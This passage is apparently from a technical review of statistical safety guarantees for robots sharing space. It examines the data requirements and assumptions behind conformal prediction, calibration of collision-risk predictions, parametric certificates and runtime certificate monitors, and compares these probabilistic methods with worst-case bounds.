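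The set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, whatever the distribution's shape, but the formulas need a lot of data. With three modes, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the set allows the estimated frequencies to be off by a total of 0.10. This allowance grows with each step of the horizon and reaches 5.3 after ten. The total difference between two lists of frequencies cannot exceed 2, so the data no longer restrict them. With 100,000 observations, the allowance after ten steps would be 0.12.

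The allowance for the means and covariances also depends on the obstacle's largest possible movement, which the designer must know. If that movement is six standard deviations, the formulas require at least 39,000 observations of each mode, which takes more than an hour per mode at ten observations a second.

Ning and colleagues report that their controller outperformed existing methods in numerical simulations. The guarantee assumes that the obstacle's distribution never changes, that the robots sort its movements into the right modes, and that its steps are independent. The last assumption fails for a pedestrian who swerves to avoid a robot.

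### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any prediction model, however poor, to bound its next error with a chosen probability. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) applies it to robots with unknown motion noise. The basic method sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next error is no larger than this with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 past errors and δ = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

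The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time. A risk of 0.00001 requires 99,999 past errors. This is fewer than the scenario approach requires, because the probability here also averages over the data sets that could have been drawn and so gives no separate confidence for the designer's particular data set.

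Independent errors from a fixed distribution are exchangeable. Errors that grow as tyres wear down are not, because large ones tend to come late.

Agents that react to one another cause a deeper problem. Suppose one robot records its errors in predicting a neighbour, computes a bound from them and widens its safety margin accordingly. The neighbour now has more room and drives differently, so the recorded errors no longer represent its behaviour. If the neighbour is still learning, each update also changes its controller, which makes the earlier errors out of date. Using only recent errors helps when behaviour changes slowly, but it leaves a smaller sample, and 100 errors cannot justify a risk bound much below 1%.

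Adaptive conformal prediction responds to changes by adjusting the level at which it reads off the bound:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + η(δ − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With δ = 5% and η = 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 0.095 and each success raises it by 0.005. Nineteen successes therefore offset one miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 5% even if the distribution changes.

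This guarantee covers only the average probability of a miss. Over H steps, that average can exceed δ by up to (δ(0) + η)/(Hη), where δ(0) is the starting level. In this example the excess can reach only 0.15 percentage points over 1,000 steps, but 19 percentage points over the eight-step planning horizon that Zhou and colleagues use in most of their simulations.

A single miss can also push the level below zero. No past error is then large enough to serve as the bound, so the formula returns an infinite bound, and no control can satisfy a constraint with an infinite margin. A smaller η keeps a single miss from causing this, but the bound then adapts more slowly. With η = 0.001, more than 50 misses in a row could occur before the bound became infinite.

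Zhou and colleagues tested their method in simulations of up to 30 robots, using 20 random seeds. They report that it avoided collisions, while a barrier function that ignored the noise did not. They obtained the same result with six simulated wheeled robots among three obstacles. That barrier function is a weak baseline, and 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Although the robots shared a space, the experiment did not examine how their reactions affected the error bounds.

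### Do planners' probabilities match what happens?

A planner's collision probabilities are calibrated if collisions occur as often as it predicts. Evaluations usually report only how often robots collide or reach their goals. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) compared the predictions with the outcomes at every time step.

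They simulated a robot in a 40 m corridor with three densities of pedestrians. Their planner estimates the uncertainty in the robot's own position and in the pedestrians' future positions. They deliberately set each estimate too high or too low and ran every combination at least 100 times. The table gives the results for the densest scene:

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Average predicted risk per step | Steps with a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time (s) |
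|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Too low | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.7% | 47.3 |
| Too low | Too high | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.3% | 46.7 |
| Too high | Too low | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.4% | 56.9 |
| Too high | Too high | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.3% | 47.1 |

The predicted risk was below the observed collision rate in all 12 settings, by a factor of about 2 to more than 100. The collision rates come from successful runs only, so the true gap may be larger.

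Serfling and colleagues also scored the predictions with log loss, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. In the first row, the planner scored 1.04, while predicting the average collision rate at every step would have scored about 0.19. In the third row, the planner scored 0.13, slightly better than predicting the average rate.

However, the size of the gap may come from a mismatch between two definitions of collision rather than from misjudged uncertainty. According to the paper's formulas, the planner counts a collision when a pedestrian is inside a square with 0.8 m sides around the robot. The evaluation counts one whenever a pedestrian is less than 0.8 m away, which covers about three times the area. The evaluation would therefore count a pedestrian 0.7 m away as a collision even if the planner knew every position exactly and predicted no risk. Comparisons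 between rows are more reliable because the mismatch affects every row.

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that overstating the second uncertainty as well made the robot faster and cut its success rate from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose a robot estimates that a pedestrian is 1 m away, and a collision means a distance below 0.8 m. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each direction, the collision probability is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 1 m it rises to 18%, but with 5 m it falls to about 1%, because the pedestrian could be almost anywhere. A planner with a 5% limit would therefore stop when the standard deviation is 1 m but drive on when it is 5 m, even though the estimate is then least certain. A buffer that must contain the pedestrian's true position with 99% probability, like the one in Dergachev and Yakovlev's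 planner, avoids this problem because it always grows with the uncertainty.

The study doesn't show that accurate uncertainty always leads to the best performance. In the densest scene, 78% of runs reached the goal with the planner's default settings, fewer than with two of the four deliberately distorted settings. The direction of the error also varies between planners. Serfling and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed.

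### Certificates for a range of noise models

A designer who knows the noise only roughly can look for a certificate that covers a range of models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the unknown parameters to the state as constants. The usual certificate conditions must then hold for every parameter value in the range. Its program searches for polynomial certificates and can also split the range into values where the specification holds and values where it fails.

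For the two robots, the sixth-power certificate limits the risk over 1,000 steps to at most 1.5% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The limit rises to 4.5% if the standard deviation can be anything up to 0.12 m. Both limits assume Gaussian noise, so the certificate would not cover the slipping wheel.

The controllers that Mallik and Žikelić construct may also depend on the parameters. A robot can use such a controller only if it can measure the parameters' true values during operation. Otherwise, the designer needs a single controller that works for every value the parameters might take.

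### Watching a certificate during operation

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, check whether a certificate still holds after deployment. A barrier certificate limits how much its value may rise per step on average. One large rise proves nothing, because it could be chance, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. It does this by placing imaginary bets that the certificate will rise by more than its limit:

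1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation, it stakes a share λ of its wealth.
3. It computes a score W, which is positive if the certificate rose by more than the permitted average, and scales it so that W is never below −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20.

While the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. This makes the wealth a supermartingale, so the chance that it reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

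In one example, a robot climbing a hill is modelled as slipping back in a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 3/4 and a step forward scores −1/4. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875, so the average factor is exactly 1 if the model is right. If the robot actually slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

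Real violations may occur only in part of the state space. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compared three ways of choosing the stake from past scores, which weight all scores equally, favour recent ones, or favour those from nearby states. The table gives the number of detections in 50 simulated runs, with the median delay in observations where at least half the runs raised an alarm:

| System and change | Steps in violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
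|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Across 18 settings of this kind, the monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 84% of runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 30%. On 16 learned controllers with neural certificates under changed dynamics, that monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the others.

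The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds. In the fifth row, every step violated the condition, yet each monitor raised no alarm in more than half the runs. Small violations take a long time to detect because the required number of observations can grow with the inverse square of the average score.

A collision could also happen before the monitor detects that the noise model is wrong. At ten observations a second, 3,043 observations take five minutes and 28,507 take 48 minutes. The slipping wheel would be difficult because almost all of the evidence comes from one step in 1,000, so the monitor would need several slips to detect it. Meanwhile, for robots that aim for the middle of the interval, the slipping raises the true risk over 1,000 steps to 4.4%, well above the certified 1.5%.

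An alarm could switch the robots to a backup controller. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the design of such responses to future work.

### Is a bound easier to defend?

Advocates of worst-case methods can reply that a bound based on physical limits avoids these problems. A neighbour's motors limit how far it can move in a tenth of a second, however it reacts and whatever it has learned, so the guarantee requires neither exchangeable errors nor a fixed distribution.

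This does not address the objection by Mestres and colleagues that errors in a robot's estimate of its own position can be unbounded. A robot that mistakes one corridor for an identical one could misjudge its position by many metres, and limits on its motors do not prevent this.

If the bound comes from data, it is an estimate too. Suppose a designer records 299,572 disturbances and takes the largest as the bound. The designer can then be 95% confident that at most one disturbance in 100,000 will exceed it. This is the same as the scenario guarantee, so a controller designed to be robust to disturbances within the bound still has only a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

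The slipping wheel makes the assumed noise bound of 0.6 m wrong. Gaussian noise alone exceeds 0.6 m once in 19 months, but with the slips this happens about every seven minutes. With the supposed worst-case margin of 0.60 m, robots that drive as close together as the margin allows come too close in 11% of 1,000-step runs. With the chance-constrained margin of 0.43 m, they come too close in 18% of runs. Both designs use a wrong noise model, and the worst-case design does better only because its margin is wider.

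Several of the probabilistic methods also need a bound, including Hoeffding's inequality, the controller of Ning and colleagues, and the Gaussian-process shield. The scenario approach and conformal prediction don't need one, but they require future disturbances to resemble past ones. A designer could therefore use physical limits for the neighbours' movements, because those movements may change as the neighbours react and learn, and recorded samples for sensor errors, because they have no obvious physical limit.
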